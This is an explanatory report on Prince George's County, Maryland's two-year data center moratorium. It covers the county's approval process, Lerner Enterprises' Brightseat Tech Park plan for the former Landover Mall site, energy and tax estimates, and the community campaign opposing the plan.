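# Prince George's County's two-year data center moratorium and the plan for the Landover Mall site

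## How Prince George's County approves a data center

On July 7, 2026, the council of Prince George's County, Maryland, voted to pause approvals of new data centers for up to two years. It was then the longest such pause in the state, according to Inside Climate News' *Maryland County Adopts a Two-year Moratorium on Data Center Development*. How much the pause affects a project depends on how far the project has already moved through the county's approval process.

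Prince George's County borders Washington, D.C., on the east. Nearly a million people live there, and most of them have been Black since the early 1990s. Many work for the federal government. The Daily Record's *Data centers spark ‘fight for the soul’ of a mostly Black MD county* describes a bedroom community with a weak commercial base, where a casino hotel is among the biggest economic contributors. It reports that the county's deficit could reach $157 million over seven years. Data centers appeal to a local government in that position largely because they bring in property tax without adding children to the schools. In 2021 David Iannucci, then head of the county's economic development corporation, told council members that a $500 million data center could yield about $66 million in taxes over ten years. He hoped for one a year. The county already has five data centers, according to its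 planning department.

### What counts as a data center

A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power and cooling equipment they need. Some companies run data centers for their own use, while others lease space and equipment to many customers.

A data center's size is usually given in megawatts. A megawatt is a million watts, and it measures how fast a site draws electricity at a given moment, whereas a household bill measures the total used over a month. The Daily Record equates the planned demand of the Brightseat Tech Park campus on the old Landover Mall site, 820 megawatts, with the needs of 656,000 homes, or 800 homes per megawatt.

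"Hyperscale" is the industry's term for very large data centers, usually those drawing tens or hundreds of megawatts. It has no fixed legal meaning, and lawmakers set different size thresholds. The Banner (2026) reported that neighboring Montgomery County settled in July 2026 on a definition of "data center" that starts at 25 megawatts, or the power used by roughly 20,000 homes on the same conversion. Prince George's zoning law defines data centers without a power threshold.

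Artificial intelligence accounts for much of the recent demand. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialized chips at once, then need more chips to answer users' requests. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and cooling them takes more electricity. Inside Climate News links the surge in data center construction to the federal push to lead the world in AI, and links rising utility bills to that construction.

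County zoning law uses a category called the *qualified data center*, which the council took from section 11-239 of Maryland's tax code. That section lets data centers buy equipment free of sales tax. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a data center qualifies if, within three years of applying for the exemption, its owner has invested at least $5 million in equipment and created at least five full-time jobs. The minimum investment is $2 million in "Tier I" areas, which the Maryland Department of Commerce's *Data Center Maryland Sales and Use Tax Exemption Incentive Program* lists as Baltimore City, nine counties, and federal Opportunity Zones anywhere in the state. Prince George's is not one of the nine, so the $5 million minimum applies there except in Opportunity Zones. The jobs must pay 150 percent of the state minimum wage, or $22.50 an hour in 2026.

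These minimums are very low. Iannucci's example cost a hundred times the $5 million minimum. A labor superintendent who briefed the Prince George's County Data Center Task Force in June 2025 spoke of 75 to 100 permanent staff and up to 1,800 construction workers, according to the Task Force's *Qualified Data Centers in Prince George's County* (2025). The word "qualified" therefore covers both a modest server building with five employees and a hyperscale campus, which count as the same use of land.

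The definition borrowed from tax law is also hard to apply in zoning, because the tax test depends on money already spent and people already hired, while a planner has to classify a building that does not exist yet. Zoneomics' *Bowie City Zoning Code*, a copy of the county ordinance filed under one of the county's cities, includes a general description of a data center after the reference to the tax law. That description probably lets officials treat any ordinary data center as qualified without waiting for proof of spending and hiring. The ordinance also follows the state law "as amended from time to time," so state legislators could change a county zoning term without a county vote.

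### Who holds which power

Maryland counties have only the land-use power that the state legislature grants them, as Harrell (2015) explained for the state's highest court in *County Council of Prince George's County v. Zimmer Development Company*. In Prince George's, several bodies share that power.

The elected County Council passes the county's laws and sits as the District Council when it deals with zoning. The appointed Planning Board decides subdivision and site plan applications. It is part of the Maryland-National Capital Park and Planning Commission, which is separate from the county government. The elected County Executive heads the county's administration and has no vote on subdivisions or site plans. The Department of Permitting, Inspections and Enforcement (DPIE), which is under the County Executive, issues construction permits.

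The council cannot overrule the Planning Board simply because it dislikes a project. In *Zimmer*, a dispute over design plans for a property in Adelphi, Harrell held that the council was acting as an appeals body and could reverse the board only if the board's decision lacked substantial evidence, was arbitrary, or rested on a legal error. The council lost again ten years later, after the board unanimously approved two warehouses totaling 306,000 square feet and the council called the case up for review and reversed the approval. *In the Matter of Northpoint Realty Partners, LLC* (2025), written by Berger for the Appellate Court of Maryland, upheld a ruling that the council had misread the zoning ordinance.

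### The order of approvals

Section 27-2300 of the zoning ordinance sets out five steps.

| Step | What it settles | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Zoning | Which uses the land may have | District Council |
| 2. Preliminary plan of subdivision | How the land divides into lots and streets, and whether public facilities can serve it | Planning Board |
| 3. Detailed site plan | The exact buildings, layout, landscaping and screening | Planning Board, subject to review by the District Council |
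| 4. Final plat of subdivision | The precise lot lines for the land records | Planning Board |
| 5. Grading, building, and use and occupancy permits | Moving earth, constructing, and opening the building | DPIE |

Nature Forward (2026), a conservation group that opposes the Landover plan, paraphrases this list and matches the code except for one omitted provision. That provision lets the Planning Board approve a final plat before the detailed site plan if its technical staff find that the site plan will not affect the plat.

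**Zoning.** The council has made qualified data centers a "by right" use in many zones, so an owner who meets the written standards needs no special vote. The Task Force's November 2025 list of these zones includes industrial zones, general commercial land, neighborhood and town activity centers, and rural residential and agricultural land. A rural residential site needs at least 25 acres, and the applicant must mail information to a wide set of stakeholders 30 days before applying. An agricultural site needs 125 acres and must adjoin a 500-megawatt power facility. The county bars data centers near its designated transit centers and in parts of its Innovation Corridor. If a site's zoning does not allow a data center, the owner must ask the District Council for a rezoning, which the council decides at a public hearing.

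At the **preliminary plan of subdivision** stage, the Planning Board checks whether local facilities can support the project. The Prince George's County Council's *Development Review*, an older guide to the process, lists these facilities as roads, schools, fire and rescue, police, water and sewer. The list does not include electricity, even though that is a data center's main demand. The board also looks at stormwater, woodland and access.

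It is unclear how much of a public hearing a data center gets in the subdivision process. The Task Force criticized a "lack of public hearings" in its summary but later wrote that the subdivision rules "may require" one. According to the council's guide, most preliminary plans go before the board at a regular meeting. Anyone can attend, but the Task Force found that residents often learned of projects only after approval.

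The **detailed site plan** review is the public's best chance to take part in decisions on most kinds of development that need such a plan. The county posts a sign on the property and notifies adjoining owners by mail, and anyone interested may speak at the hearing. A party to the case may then appeal to the District Council, or the council may take up the case on its own initiative.

Most data centers do not need a detailed site plan. In 2021 the council passed CB-001-2021, which exempted qualified data centers from this step, and the new zoning ordinance of April 2022 kept the exemption for every zone except agricultural land. The detailed site plan is the only point after zoning at which the code gives elected officials a say over an individual project. Where the zoning already allowed a data center, the exemption removed that say along with a hearing. A 2024 bill, CB-052-2024, would also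 have exempted data centers from the preliminary plan, but the council tabled it after strong public opposition.

The **final plat** review is mostly a technical check. According to the County Council's *Subdivision Process*, staff compare the plat with the approved preliminary plan, and the Planning Board then has 30 days to act and need not hold a public hearing. The plat becomes a legal record once it is entered in the county's land records.

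The director of the county's Department of Permitting, Inspections and Enforcement (DPIE) decides on permits after a recommendation from the planning director, according to the table of responsibilities in the administrative part of Zoneomics' *Bowie City Zoning Code*. Anyone contesting a permit goes to the county's Board of Appeals, and the council has no role.

A lawsuit does not necessarily delay the approval process. In a case under the earlier code, Maryland courts allowed a developer to go on to the next step while opponents challenged the previous one, unless a court or the District Council had ordered a stay. Brightseat Tech Park has had its preliminary plan since 2024 and, in Nature Forward's reading, is exempt from the detailed site plan, so a pause on those two steps would not affect it.

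### Ordinances, resolutions and executive orders

A pause passed as an ordinance begins as a bill. Once the council enacts it, it changes the county code and stays in force until another bill changes the code again. Under an older version of the rules in Zoneomics' *College Park City Zoning Code*, the council must introduce every amendment to zoning law as a bill.

A resolution does not change the text of the code. The council uses resolutions for temporary or administrative business. The two-year moratorium is a resolution, CR-066-2026, as was the council's first pause in September 2025. Conduit Street's *Prince George’s Pauses Data Center Approvals Amid Policy Review* (2025) described the first pause as a 180-day stop on permits and subdivision plans that would end early if the council passed new data center legislation.

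An executive order is an instruction from the County Executive to the departments under that office. County Executive Aisha Braveboy issued the first order pausing data center permits in September 2025, according to The Daily Record. She extended the pause more than once. Prince George's County's *Executive Order No. 15-2026* (2026) again paused accepting, considering and processing permit applications for qualified data centers. This blocks the last of the five steps, which DPIE controls. The order does not bind the Planning Board, which could keep approving subdivisions unless something else stopped it. An executive order is the easiest of these measures to undo, because the County Executive can withdraw it or let it expire without a vote.

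### What a moratorium is for

A moratorium temporarily stops a government from accepting or deciding certain kinds of applications. Governments usually adopt one to gain time to write new rules before developers secure approvals under the old ones. Commissioners in Worcester County, on Maryland's Atlantic coast, gave that reason in July 2026 when they halted data center permits for 12 months while staff drafted zoning regulations (Worcester County, 2026). State Senator Katie Fry Hester, who led the legislature's work on data centers, told Inside Climate News that counties "need time to get their zoning ordinances or the regulations up to date."

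Unlike a ban, a moratorium expires, and the existing rules then return unless the council has replaced them. A moratorium generally does not cancel approvals already granted, and new legislation may also leave them in place. When Prince George's replaced its whole zoning ordinance in 2022, it "grandfathered" older approvals, letting their holders continue to the next steps under the old rules. Berger noted that Maryland courts generally apply a change in zoning law to pending cases, except where that would disturb "vested" rights, those an owner has already secured under the earlier law.

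### Timeline

- **March 2021:** The council exempted qualified data centers from detailed site plans.
- **April 1, 2022:** The county's current zoning ordinance took effect.
- **March 2024:** The Planning Board approved the preliminary plan for Brightseat Tech Park.
- **April 15, 2025:** The council created the Qualified Data Center Task Force.
- **September 2025:** Braveboy issued the first permit hold.
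- **September 16, 2025:** The council adopted a 180-day pause, CR-98-2025.
- **November 2025:** The Task Force issued its final report.
- **January 23, 2026:** Braveboy signed a new permit hold, Executive Order No. 1 (2026).
- **June 29, 2026:** Braveboy extended the permit hold, to September 30.
- **July 7, 2026:** The council adopted the two-year moratorium, CR-066-2026.

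## The Landover Mall plan and its approval in 2024

Lerner Enterprises, a real estate company in Rockville, Maryland, opened Landover Mall in 1972. The mall closed in 2002 and was demolished in 2006, but Sears owned its part of the land and stayed until 2014, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. The site is now a vacant lot of about 87 acres where Landover Road meets the Capital Beltway, the highway that circles Washington. The Commanders' football stadium is nearby. Nature Forward also lists apartment complexes, a park, grocery stores and a children's hospital around the site.

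### Earlier plans for the site

In May 2009 the county approved a plan for a downtown centered on the old mall. The plan, called Landover Gateway, included office towers, a civic center, a main street and several new neighborhoods. The Prince George's County Planning Department's *Landover Gateway Sector Plan and Sectional Map Amendment Progress Report* (2025) counts 16 of the plan's 293 recommendations as complete, and nobody has built anything on the mall site. County planners now think the downtown may no longer be feasible, partly because of the data center proposal, a weak market and changes in where the county wants its offices. The Purple Line, a light rail line that the 2009 plan relied on, does not reach Landover.

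At various times Lerner proposed a hospital and a complex of offices, homes, shops and a hotel for the site. In 2018 it put the land up for sale and advertised it as a possible data center site, three years before the county wrote data centers into its zoning law.

The best-known prospect for the site was a new FBI headquarters. The bureau had wanted to leave its 1975 building in downtown Washington for some 15 years. President Trump's first administration canceled the search in 2017, and the Biden administration restarted it in 2022. The competing sites were in Landover, Greenbelt, which is also in Prince George's County, and Springfield, Virginia. In August 2023, while the contest was still open, Lerner filed an early application with the county for a "qualified data center" at Landover. Data Center Dynamics described the data center as a potential backup. Greenbelt won in November 2023.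 Early in 2024, Lerner's affiliate applied for a preliminary plan of subdivision for Brightseat Tech Park.

The planned downtown had stalled long before Lerner turned to a data center, which it did after the FBI went elsewhere. That history helps explain why some people who care about urban planning supported the project, and why many neighbors, after waiting two decades, felt they were getting the wrong thing.

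### What Lerner wants to build

The applicant is Brightseat Associates LLC, an affiliate of Lerner Enterprises and The Tower Companies. Lerner Enterprises belongs to the family of Theodore Lerner, who owned the Washington Nationals baseball team and died in February 2023.

Most of the published figures come from Lerner Enterprises. Brendel, in *$5B Data Center Campus on Former Landover Mall Footprint Could Break Ground*, took them from county approvals and an email by Lerner's Jaclyn Cohen. The campus would have 4.1 million square feet of data centers on about 87 acres, with about $5 billion of investment and up to 820 megawatts of power. A rendering from Lerner shows five buildings. Cohen expected construction to begin in 2026 or 2027. Later coverage, including in The Washington Informer, repeats these figures.

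Lerner's plan calls for more floor area than the 87-acre site has land, which is about 3.8 million square feet. Roads, landscaping and electrical equipment would also take up part of the site, so the buildings would need several stories.

The plan's power figure is often repeated but not fully settled. According to Nature Forward, Lerner first proposed five buildings of about 100 megawatts each, or 500 megawatts in all, then gave a total of 820 megawatts in a 2024 presentation, which averages 164 megawatts per building. Nature Forward gives no reason for the change.

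The figures may differ because Lerner decided to put more equipment in each building. Or they may measure different things, with 820 megawatts as the most the campus could draw and 500 as something closer to its ordinary use. Cohen wrote of what the campus "could accommodate," which suggests that 820 is a maximum.

Dividing 820 megawatts by 4.1 million square feet gives exactly 200 watts per square foot, which is suspiciously round. My guess is that a planner chose that number, but the arithmetic alone can't confirm it.

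The total power is not high for this much floor space. Sage Policy Group's *The Economic & Fiscal Impacts of Data Center Development* (2025), a consultants' study hosted on the Maryland Tech Council's website, assumes a 300-megawatt data center of 800,000 square feet in the same county. At the same power per square foot, Lerner's buildings would draw more than 1,500 megawatts.

Lerner has not publicly named a tenant or a source for the power. Coalition for Smarter Growth's *Testimony*, a letter supporting the project, listed existing power infrastructure among the site's advantages, but WTOP's *Why Prince George’s Co. voted against data centers*, from November 2024, reported that infrastructure problems might make Landover too expensive. Both could be right, because power lines near a site may have far less than 820 megawatts to spare. Maryland does not require a developer to disclose plans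 to generate power on site, according to Nature Forward, and a 2024 state law loosened the rules on backup generators.

It is also unclear whether Lerner would run the campus. The company has no data centers in its current portfolio. In Gainesville, Virginia, it applied for a special use permit for a data center on 103.3 acres, and six months later sold the land to NTT Data, a Japanese technology company. The 2022 sale price was $257.4 million, or about $2.5 million an acre. Lerner may have a similar sale in mind for Landover, where a buyer would be paying partly for the approvals, but it has not said so.

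### How much electricity the campus would use

A year has 8,760 hours, so a campus drawing 820 megawatts without a break would use 7,183,200 megawatt-hours, or about 7.2 terawatt-hours.

Actual use would almost certainly be lower, because tenants fill buildings gradually, servers are not always busy, and operators keep capacity in reserve for equipment failures and hot days. Lerner has published no expected load, but if the finished campus averaged 70 percent of its maximum, it would draw 574 megawatts and use about 5 terawatt-hours a year.

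The comparison with homes also assumes The Daily Record's ratio of 800 homes per megawatt, which implies that an average home uses about 10,950 kilowatt-hours a year. Prince George's County had 359,957 housing units in 2020, according to its Planning Department. The table applies those numbers to both of Lerner's power figures.

| Campus maximum and load | Energy per year | Equivalent homes | Compared with all homes in the county |
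|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 820 MW, full load | 7.2 TWh | 656,000 | 1.8 times |
| 820 MW, 70 percent load | 5.0 TWh | 459,200 | 1.3 times |
| 500 MW, full load | 4.4 TWh | 400,000 | 1.1 times |
| 500 MW, 70 percent load | 3.1 TWh | 280,000 | 0.8 times |

Nature Forward's *Data Center Community Meeting* (2025), a flyer for an October 2025 meeting, warned that the data center would use twice as much energy as all the county's homes. If "energy" means electricity, that is a fair rounding of the top row, but it treats the maximum as normal use. Even in the lowest row, the campus would use about four-fifths as much electricity as all the county's homes.

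The flyer's other comparison, that the campus would use twice as much water as all Landover residents, is harder to judge because water use depends heavily on the cooling system. Some systems evaporate water continuously, while others recirculate the same liquid but use more electricity.

### What the county would earn

The usual estimate of the project's tax revenue is $13.7 million a year. The Daily Record traced the figure to a project presentation booklet and called it local tax revenue, while The Banner later described it as revenue for the county. The difference matters a little because local tax revenue could include the separate property tax that the Maryland-National Capital Park and Planning Commission levies in Prince George's.

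Neither newspaper said how many buildings the figure covers, what they would be worth, whether it includes tax on the servers, or whether it allows for a tax break. The county taxes land and buildings at $1 per $100 of assessed value. If the whole $13.7 million came from this tax, the campus would have an assessed value of $1.37 billion, just over a quarter of the planned investment.

Other estimates for data centers in the county are proportionally much higher, though scaling them up to the size of Brightseat Tech Park gives only a crude comparison. Iannucci's 2021 estimate comes to $6.6 million a year for a $500 million data center. Sage Policy Group estimated $19.9 million a year from its much smaller example.

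| Estimate | Project it describes | Yearly tax | Scaled to Brightseat Tech Park |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Project booklet | The Landover campus | $13.7 million | $13.7 million |
| Iannucci, 2021 | $500 million data center | $6.6 million | $66 million, by investment |
| Sage Policy Group | 300 MW, 800,000 square feet | $19.9 million | $54 million by power; $102 million by floor area |

Sage's total consists of $11.8 million from taxes on personal property (mostly servers and other equipment), $8 million from real property taxes, and $0.1 million from income tax. The income tax is small because the data center would employ only about 100 people, and county residents hold only about a third of the jobs in the county. Sage assumed one employee for every 8,000 square feet. At that ratio, Landover would have a little over 500 permanent jobs.

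The study leaves out the county's tax break for data center equipment and contains at least one clear mistake. Sage expects $9.5 million a year from a state charge of $0.00062 per kilowatt-hour, but a 300-megawatt data center running constantly would owe only about $1.6 million. The mistake inflates the estimate of state revenue but does not affect the estimate for the county.

The missing tax break matters more for Prince George's. In 2020 the county gave itself the power to waive up to 100 percent of the personal property tax on a large data center for five years, up to 50 percent for the next five, and up to 25 percent for five more. If the full waivers applied to Sage's example and the equipment's value stayed constant, they would reduce the county's revenue over 15 years by about $103 million, from a potential $299 million. In each of the first five years, the county would collect $8.1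 million instead of $19.9 million.

Yet even a full waiver would not explain the low Landover figure, since the waiver does not apply to land and buildings. On Sage's assumptions, those alone would bring in about $41 million a year at Landover, three times the booklet's total. The booklet may describe an early phase or assume a much lower assessment. Without the booklet's calculations, the $13.7 million is poor evidence for supporters that the county would receive that much, or for opponents that it would receive no more.

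If the $13.7 million figure is accurate, it would cover about 9 percent of the county's operating deficit, which Streetcar Suburbs News put at $147 million for fiscal 2026. At the October 2025 meeting in Landover, county officials cited the revenue in support of the data center, along with the hundreds of jobs they said it would create, at least during construction.

### How the project won approval without a council vote

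The council never voted on Brightseat Tech Park. Over the preceding years it had passed general laws that made such a vote unnecessary.

The first concerned taxes. The Maryland General Assembly's *Sales and Use Tax and Personal Property Tax* (2020) exempted qualifying data center equipment from sales tax and let counties reduce or eliminate their own property tax on it. Prince George's County used that power within months through CB-55-2020, a bill from the office of Angela Alsobrooks, then County Executive and now a U.S. senator. The council adopted the bill on November 17, 2020, and it took effect on January 4, 2021, according to a notice from the Prince George's County Council (2020).

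The Prince George's County Council's law *Qualified Data Centers* (2020) offers the 15-year schedule to projects that invest at least $200 million and create at least 15 jobs. A smaller, ten-year break starts at $50 million and five jobs. The county must first find that a project would benefit its tax revenues and economy overall and would be in the public interest. The council does not vote on individual deals, but the County Executive must notify it in writing within 60 days of an agreement, stating the recipient, the expected jobs, and the size and length of the break. A $5 billion campus would easily meet the investment threshold, though there is no public sign that Lerner has such an agreement.

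The second law, CB-001-2021, created the qualified data center as a land use and allowed it in the county's industrial zones and seven others, including those for rural residential land, commercial offices, shopping centers and mixed-use areas near transit. It also added section 27-464.10 to the zoning ordinance then in force. According to the Prince George's County Data Center Task Force, that section exempted data centers from both the detailed site plan and an earlier stage called the conceptual site plan, each of which had required a public hearing.

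The bill moved quickly. Prince George's County Council's *Progress of Legislation (Council Bill)* (2021) shows that members first presented it on January 12, 2021. Council members Thomas Dernoga and Calvin Hawkins offered a competing data center bill on January 28, but it never left committee. At a February committee meeting, Iannucci argued that the county had to compete with places that approved data centers faster.

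The council voted on March 16, at an online meeting during the pandemic. All eleven members had become sponsors of the bill, and all voted for it. They also suspended their rules so that the law would take effect the same day. Prince George's County Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2021) record written comments and one person who signed up to speak but could not attend. The minutes do not give that person's position, but The Daily Record reported that the person and some of the letter writers opposed the bill.

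The 2022 zoning ordinance kept the exemption from the detailed site plan. Its rules for town activity centers probably applied to the Landover site, since the county's general plan designates the whole Landover Gateway area as a town center. Those rules allow data centers by right, so a developer could build one without the council's approval in an area that planners had reserved for a downtown.

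The zoning already allowed a data center on the site, so Lerner's application needed only the Planning Board's approval. Megan Sayles noted in the AFRO newspaper that the project did not need the council's approval. The board approved the preliminary plan in March 2024, at most about three months after Lerner applied. The final plat followed on October 16, 2024.

Neither approval lets Lerner start building. The company still needs grading and building permits, and Shayla Adams-Stafford, the council member for Landover, told The Daily Record after the Task Force reported in November 2025 that it had not applied for any more permits. Lerner may also face another review. WCBM's *Landover data center project faces new hurdle* (2026) reported in November 2026 that a change in county rules could be a major obstacle. Abamu (2026), in *An unexpected activist emerged to help block a $5 billion data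 center*, credited a community campaign with blocking the project, although a photo caption with the story still describes what would happen "if the project is built."

### What notice the public received

Opponents say the county approved the plan in 2024 without properly consulting residents. Nature Forward makes the strongest charge, that the board acted "without notice or opportunity to comment publicly." The petition *Stop Data Center at Former Landover Mall Site* makes a weaker one, that the county did not adequately inform or involve the community before the final approval.

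The stronger charge is hard to reconcile with a letter from the Coalition for Smarter Growth, a Washington-area group that favors dense development served by transit. The letter is undated, but Cheryl Cort, who wrote it, addressed it to the Planning Board's chair and described it as testimony on a "proposed project." She knew the plan in some detail, and welcomed its reuse of a paved, vacant site, its two parks, and its improvements for walking and cycling. She also asked the board for small shops along Landover Road to soften the bulk of the buildings, slower traffic, better buses, and protection for ratepayers from the cost of grid upgrades. At least one outside group therefore knew about the application and had a way to comment on it.

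That does not show that the neighbors knew, since a regional advocacy group follows planning agendas as part of its work, unlike a family in a nearby apartment. There was also no detailed site plan review, so the neighbors did not get the sign and letters that come with one. The Planning Board's case file should show what letters and signs the preliminary plan involved, and would be better evidence than either side's recollection.

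Some indirect evidence suggests that the approval drew little public notice. In November 2024, eight months after the board's decision and a month after the final plat, WTOP still described a data center at Landover as the subject of "discussions." Almost a year later, WTOP's *Dozens rally in Prince George's County against data center project* (2025) reported critics' complaint that the project was much further along than people might have thought. The most defensible conclusion is that the public had a formal chance to comment, but many people who lived nearby did not know about it.

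### Why the council held back the November 2024 bill

The county executive's office wanted to go further with a 2024 bill, CB-052-2024, which would also have exempted data centers from the preliminary plan of subdivision. The bill moved quietly through committee and came up for a final vote in November, on the last day of that year's legislative session.

This time residents came to object. Janet Gingold of the county's Sierra Club said the bill would remove the "only remaining opportunity" for the Planning Board and the public to examine a project. She was largely right about data centers on land with the right zoning, because the 2021 law had already removed the site plans. Greg Smith of Sustainable Hyattsville objected to the load that data centers were putting on Maryland's power plants and transmission lines. Angie Rodgers, a county economic development official, replied that the county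 had maps of the likely places and that data centers would not appear on every available parcel, though the bill itself did not guarantee this.

Council members argued mostly about money. Sydney Harrison pointed to Loudoun County, Virginia, where he said data centers provided 42 percent of the local tax base. Wala Blegay answered that Loudoun had nearly 200 data centers, and that the revenue for Prince George's would be an increase but "not a windfall."

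A majority sided with Blegay and voted to hold the bill for more work the following year. Jolene Ivey, the council's chair, thought the council would have to pass the bill eventually, but she first wanted to make sure that data centers could get enough power without burdening homeowners. She also wanted the public to help draw up an overlay zone, which would map where data centers could go and set special rules for those areas. She thought a faster process would make sense once those locations were settled. The bill did not advance in the next session, and the council instead set up the Task Force to study data centers and make recommendations.

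Holding the bill did not stop Brightseat Tech Park, which already had the type of approval that the bill would have abolished, but it mattered for later projects. If the bill had passed, most new data centers would not have needed a preliminary plan or a detailed site plan. The council's 2026 moratorium pauses those two kinds of application, so it would have affected almost no projects.

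## The campaign against the project and its opponents

Taylor Frazier McCollum started an online petition against Brightseat Tech Park on June 21, 2025, fifteen months after the Planning Board approved the project. Her mother and grandfather live within a mile of the old mall. In *Stop Data Center at Former Landover Mall Site*, she urged Lerner Enterprises and the county to halt construction plans and consult residents before doing anything more with the land. She worried about noise, light, heat, property values and strain on local infrastructure. She did not ask the county to ban data centers, which she called "necessary in a digital age."

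### From a petition to a countywide campaign

Most of the signatures came in the first three months. Frazier McCollum (2025), in *Next steps in the fight!*, counted 12,705 on September 7. The Diamondback, the University of Maryland's student newspaper, reported more than 20,000 on September 18, so at least 7,300 people signed in eleven days. The next 4,000 or so took almost ten months, with The Banner putting the total at almost 24,000 on July 7, 2026. Abamu put it above 25,000 in November.

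Anyone can sign the petition, wherever they live. Nature Forward described the signers as residents, but two of the three comments featured on its page come from Severn and Waldorf, which are in other Maryland counties.

The September surge coincided with the campaign's first big rally. On September 10 protesters gathered in the rain outside the planning commission's offices in Largo, then went inside to watch a meeting of the county's data center Task Force, which did not let the public speak. The Washington Informer and WTOP reported dozens of people. In *NEXT STEPS! 10/8 Data Center Task Force Meeting*, Frazier McCollum (2025) recalled "hundreds," perhaps counting everyone who came to the meeting. Within a week the county had paused data center approvals.

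About 300 people came to the county's October 25 meeting in Landover, according to Streetcar Suburbs News. Officials had come to present their case for the project, but the audience demanded to be heard and the meeting turned into an open forum.

Opponents rallied again on July 1, 2026, outside the Wayne K. Curry Administration Building in Largo, six days before the council voted on the two-year moratorium. Nature Forward published a photograph of the rally but no attendance figure.

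By then Frazier McCollum had become the campaign's best-known figure. Abamu's profile for NPR described her as a mother who lost her apartment in 2024 after her employer cut wages, and who missed work to attend public meetings. Abamu presented the data center fight as Frazier McCollum's political awakening, but she already had political experience, though she was new to land-use disputes. The Green Party's Ellis/Andrews campaign for governor announced in 2026 that she had joined it as a data center organizer. In the announcement, she said she had belonged to the party for over a decade, and the campaign said she had canvassed for Barack Obama and worked on cannabis policy.

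### Who joined, and what they want

Nature Forward lists the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), which has branches across the country, as a main organizer of the opposition. PSL was involved early. In a September 7 update, Frazier McCollum directed supporters to the party's Instagram account for news. By October the campaign also had its own account, No Landover Data.

The coalition soon grew well beyond PSL. The *Community Sign On Letter* demands that the Landover project be canceled. Its signers include the local chapter of Indivisible, the Greenbelt Climate Action Network, a group that looks after Lower Beaverdam Creek, the University of Maryland's NAACP chapter, neighborhood associations, a Lutheran synod and a meadery. The mayors of Colmar Manor and Mount Rainier also signed, along with council members from several other towns.

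These groups agree about Landover but not about data centers in general. A developer could meet some of their objections, such as noise and diesel exhaust, by moving or redesigning the buildings. Others would apply to a data center anywhere. Greg Smith of Sustainable Hyattsville told Cahill, in *Data Center Daze*, that careful siting may reduce local harm but does nothing about global warming or the limited supply of electricity. PSL organizers also object to how AI companies use the computers. At a panel covered in Black Explosion News' *‘I’m doing it for our collective future’* (2026), Selah Goodson Bell of PSL connected data centers to facial recognition and criticized the county for spending $6 million on school security technology, including AI surveillance, while planning school budget cuts.

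Opponents with mainly local concerns tend to ask for regulation. Kamita Gray, who leads a neighborhood coalition based in Brandywine, in the south of the county, told Sayles that data centers are "not inherently negative." She wants enforceable commitments on water, noise, the grid and long-term health monitoring. Staci Hartwell of the South County Environmental Justice Coalition, who sat on the Task Force, told The Washington Informer that this "isn't an anti-technology fight." She would like homes, shops and restaurants on the mall site, though county planners doubt that the downtown they once planned there is still feasible.

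Even some of the more radical speakers were at first open to a deal. Eugene Puryear of the ANSWER Coalition, an antiwar group, hoped in September 2025 that officials would negotiate conditions with residents if they let the project go ahead.

By January 2026 the organizers had expanded their demands, and Frazier McCollum (2026), in *Upcoming Opportunities to Talk to County Leadership*, asked supporters to call for a permanent ban on hyperscale data centers in the county. One reason, according to Action Network's letter-writing campaign *Demand Prince George's County Officials Enact a Ban on AI Data Centers*, was that its organizers feared council members would publicly oppose the Landover project while accepting data centers in the already polluted south of the county. Stopping only the Landover project could then shift data centers to another neighborhood.

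The early signers asked for a halt and consultation, so their signatures are weak evidence of support for a ban. The Action Network letter covers only hyperscale data centers, while Nature Forward asks readers to support banning all data centers. A ban on new approvals would not by itself cancel the approval Lerner already has.

### The environmental justice argument

Environmental justice is the principle that poor and nonwhite communities should not bear more than their share of pollution. Nature Forward puts Landover's population at about 26,000, of whom 64 percent are Black and 27 percent Hispanic or Latino. Median household income is around $70,000, compared with $102,000 statewide.

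Residents object partly to the officials making the decisions. Brandon Forester, an activist from Upper Marlboro, told The Washington Post, in an article that The Daily Record republished, that "Black faces in high places will not save us." Most of the county's leaders and residents are Black, so Forester is objecting to officials who he believes serve developers and consultants instead of the people who elected them.

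The other part is about what the area already has to put up with. The Action Network letter calls the county the region's "dumping ground" and points to its landfills, power plants and coal ash sites. At the October meeting Donna Oriowo, a county resident, called the project environmental racism and asked why its backers had not chosen land near their own homes. Lerner already owned a large vacant site where the zoning allowed data centers, which answers the charge about motive but not the complaint that the county's rules made it easy to put an industrial building of this size beside apartments.

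Some of the campaign's pollution claims go further than the evidence. The coalition letter places Landover among the 10 percent of Maryland communities worst affected by cumulative environmental threats, but gives no source. The Action Network letter applies the same figure to the whole county rather than just Landover.

Nature Forward used a better source, the state's screening tool, MDEnviroScreen. The tool covers census tracts, which usually have a few thousand residents each. Maryland law calls a tract "underserved" if at least 25 percent of its residents have low incomes, at least 50 percent are nonwhite, or at least 15 percent have limited English. It calls a tract "overburdened" if three or more environmental health indicators, which cover pollution and health problems, rank above the 75th percentile statewide.

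Nature Forward found that, as of June 26, 2026, the tract containing the mall site counted as underserved but not overburdened. The residential tract immediately to the west did count as an environmental justice community, with a score of 69.6. Scores rose farther west, near contaminated former industrial land, mining operations and facilities that report toxic releases. One tract there also had an above-average rate of hospital visits for asthma.

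These results support part of the campaign's argument. The state does not class the site's own tract as overburdened, but exhaust from backup generators would spread beyond it, and some neighbors already live with more pollution. Nature Forward does not specify whether 69.6 is a percentile, but if it is, the scores do not support the "top 10 percent" claim for the adjacent tract. The scores also do not measure how much pollution the data center would add.

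### The case for building data centers

Supporters mostly talk about the county's finances. The Six Flags amusement park closed in 2025, the Commanders plan to move their stadium back to Washington, and thousands of federal workers have lost their jobs. In September 2026 Frazier McCollum asked the council for a fund to repair roofs, including her grandfather's. Council member Wanika Fisher, who wants some data center projects to proceed, replied that she did not see where the money would come from. Fisher said the county should discuss a data center, but she did not claim that it was the answer.

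Some critics of the Landover plan also worry about losing data center revenue. Council member Wala Blegay told Cahill that the county might have to raise residents' taxes if it turned that revenue down, and that other commercial development was slow to arrive and harder to attract than it used to be.

Business groups make the argument with fewer reservations. Alexander Austin, head of the Prince George's County Chamber of Commerce, told the council on July 7 that it had studied data centers long enough and should shorten the moratorium. Griffin Benton of the Maryland Building Industry Association told The BayNet that data centers offer counties "a quick shot of revenue." In the same article, Kelly Schulz, chief executive of the Maryland Tech Council, accepted some regulation but warned that too much would limit the industry's growth. Her organization commissioned the Sage Policy Group study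 of county revenue, so it had an interest in a high figure.

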